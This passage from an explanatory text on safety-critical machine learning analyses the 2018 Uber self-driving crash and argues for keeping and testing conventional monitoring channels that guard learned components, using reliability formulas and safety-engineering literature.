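The car hit her at 39 mph. The software had discarded her earlier positions each time it changed its classification of her, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. After the delay, it did not brake hard, because its designers allowed hard braking only to prevent a collision altogether, not to make one less severe.

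The car, a Volvo XC90, had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians but switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with this braking switched on, in 20 variations of how the pedestrian walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British research organisation, repeated the situation on a closed course with a dummy, and the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. The Volvo system may have contained learned parts, but it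 was separate from the software that failed.

Uber had also weakened the human fallback. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to one operator, which let it run more cars. On the night of the crash, the operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber had cameras that would have revealed this, but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the reason for several contributing factors.

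Uber's cars had already driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles. By the 3/n rule, that many miles without a death can rule out only death rates more than about 500 times that of the average US driver. Human operators had supervised those miles, so even this weak evidence was about the software and the operators together.

After the crash, Uber went back several steps. It stopped testing on public roads, and when it resumed nine months later, it used a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. It had also removed the one-second delay. Both technical obstacles to leaving the factory braking on had been solvable. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands had priority, and the factory braking now stayed on.

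### How the conventional channel gets weaker

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, cites a view from safety engineering that systems "tend to migrate toward the edges of safety". His *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025) lists budget cuts and staff reductions among the causes. A conventional channel that monitors a good learned component is especially vulnerable to these pressures because it seems to do nothing useful most of the time.

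Unnecessary interventions create pressure to loosen thresholds. In the earlier table of monitor settings, changing from "medium" to "quiet" makes these interventions a hundred times rarer but adds 80 accidents per million hours. Passengers notice the smoother ride within days. The additional accidents happen about once every 12,500 hours, so a small test fleet may run for months before it has one. Uber's one-second delay was this kind of trade. Uber said its cars did not brake hard for false alarms more often after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing them only at low speed.

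The fallback also becomes less reliable as the learned component improves, because it acts less often and its faults stay hidden for longer unless engineers keep testing it. Engineers should also repeat the tests after every change to the machine, since a heavier battery, for instance, can lengthen the braking distance beyond the value used in the monitor.

The third pressure comes from crediting the learned component with safety that the monitor provides. If a learned component creates one hazard per 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 99% of them, then in 10,000 hours the monitor will intervene about ten times, and there is a 90% chance that no accident happens. An accident-free record seems to show that the component is safe, but without the monitor there would have been about ten accidents. Every necessary intervention should therefore count as a failure of the learned component, even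 if nobody was hurt.

Near misses need the same treatment. Dietterich describes a pedestrian who jumps out of the way of a car that is supposed to stay at least 2 metres from everyone. The car measures a gap of more than 2 metres and records no problem, although it would have come too close if the pedestrian had stood still. He notes that AI still lacks good methods for finding such cases automatically, so people will have to look for them in the recordings.

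It also helps if the people who want better performance can't change the thresholds alone. After the crash, Uber moved its operational safety and training teams into a new safety department, independent of development and testing.

### Whether to remove the conventional channel

Suppose the learned component passes every step. One view is that the conventional channel should eventually go, because its limits will cost more safety than they add. The accident formula from the reliability section shows when this happens. A monitor reduces accidents only if the learned component creates hazards at a rate above

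λ = sh / ((1 − m)(1 − h)),

where s is the rate of unnecessary interventions, h the chance that an intervention causes an accident, and m the share of hazards the monitor misses. At the medium setting, with h = 1/1,000, this is about one hazard per 100,000 hours. A component better than that would be safer without the monitor. The conventional channel may also forbid manoeuvres that would save lives, such as swerving when braking is no longer enough.

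But the same formula supports adjusting the monitor before removing it. A monitor at the quiet setting intervenes only in the clearest cases, and its break-even point is one hazard in 9 million hours, so it remains useful long after a more sensitive monitor would do more harm than good.

The opposing view is that no feasible evidence could justify removal. Strigini (2021) argues that operational testing alone can't give confidence in safety over a much longer future. This seems right for aircraft, where demonstrating the required failure rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure, but it is less clear for cars. Showing that a component creates fewer than one hazard in 9 million hours would take about 27 million hours without one, and 10,000 cars driving eight hours a day could log that in eleven months. The cars would have to run the same model throughout, and the roads would have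 to stay representative of later use.

Even then, doubts about the argument can matter more than the number it produces. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a proof that the chance of an accident is 1 in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the proof is wrong, and the chance of an accident would then be 1 in 100, the average risk is about 1 in 1,000 per mission. The conventional channel protects against this kind of mistake because it works even if the engineers have misjudged the learned component.

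Removing the conventional channel would also make later mistakes harder to detect. While the channel is in place, it intervenes more often if the learned component gets worse, so engineers can return the component to its previous, narrower role before anyone is hurt. Without the channel, they would have to rely on near misses and accidents to notice the decline. A developer who finds the channel too restrictive can first give it better sensors, a gentler fallback or a threshold that triggers less often, and test each change in shadow operation alongside the old version.
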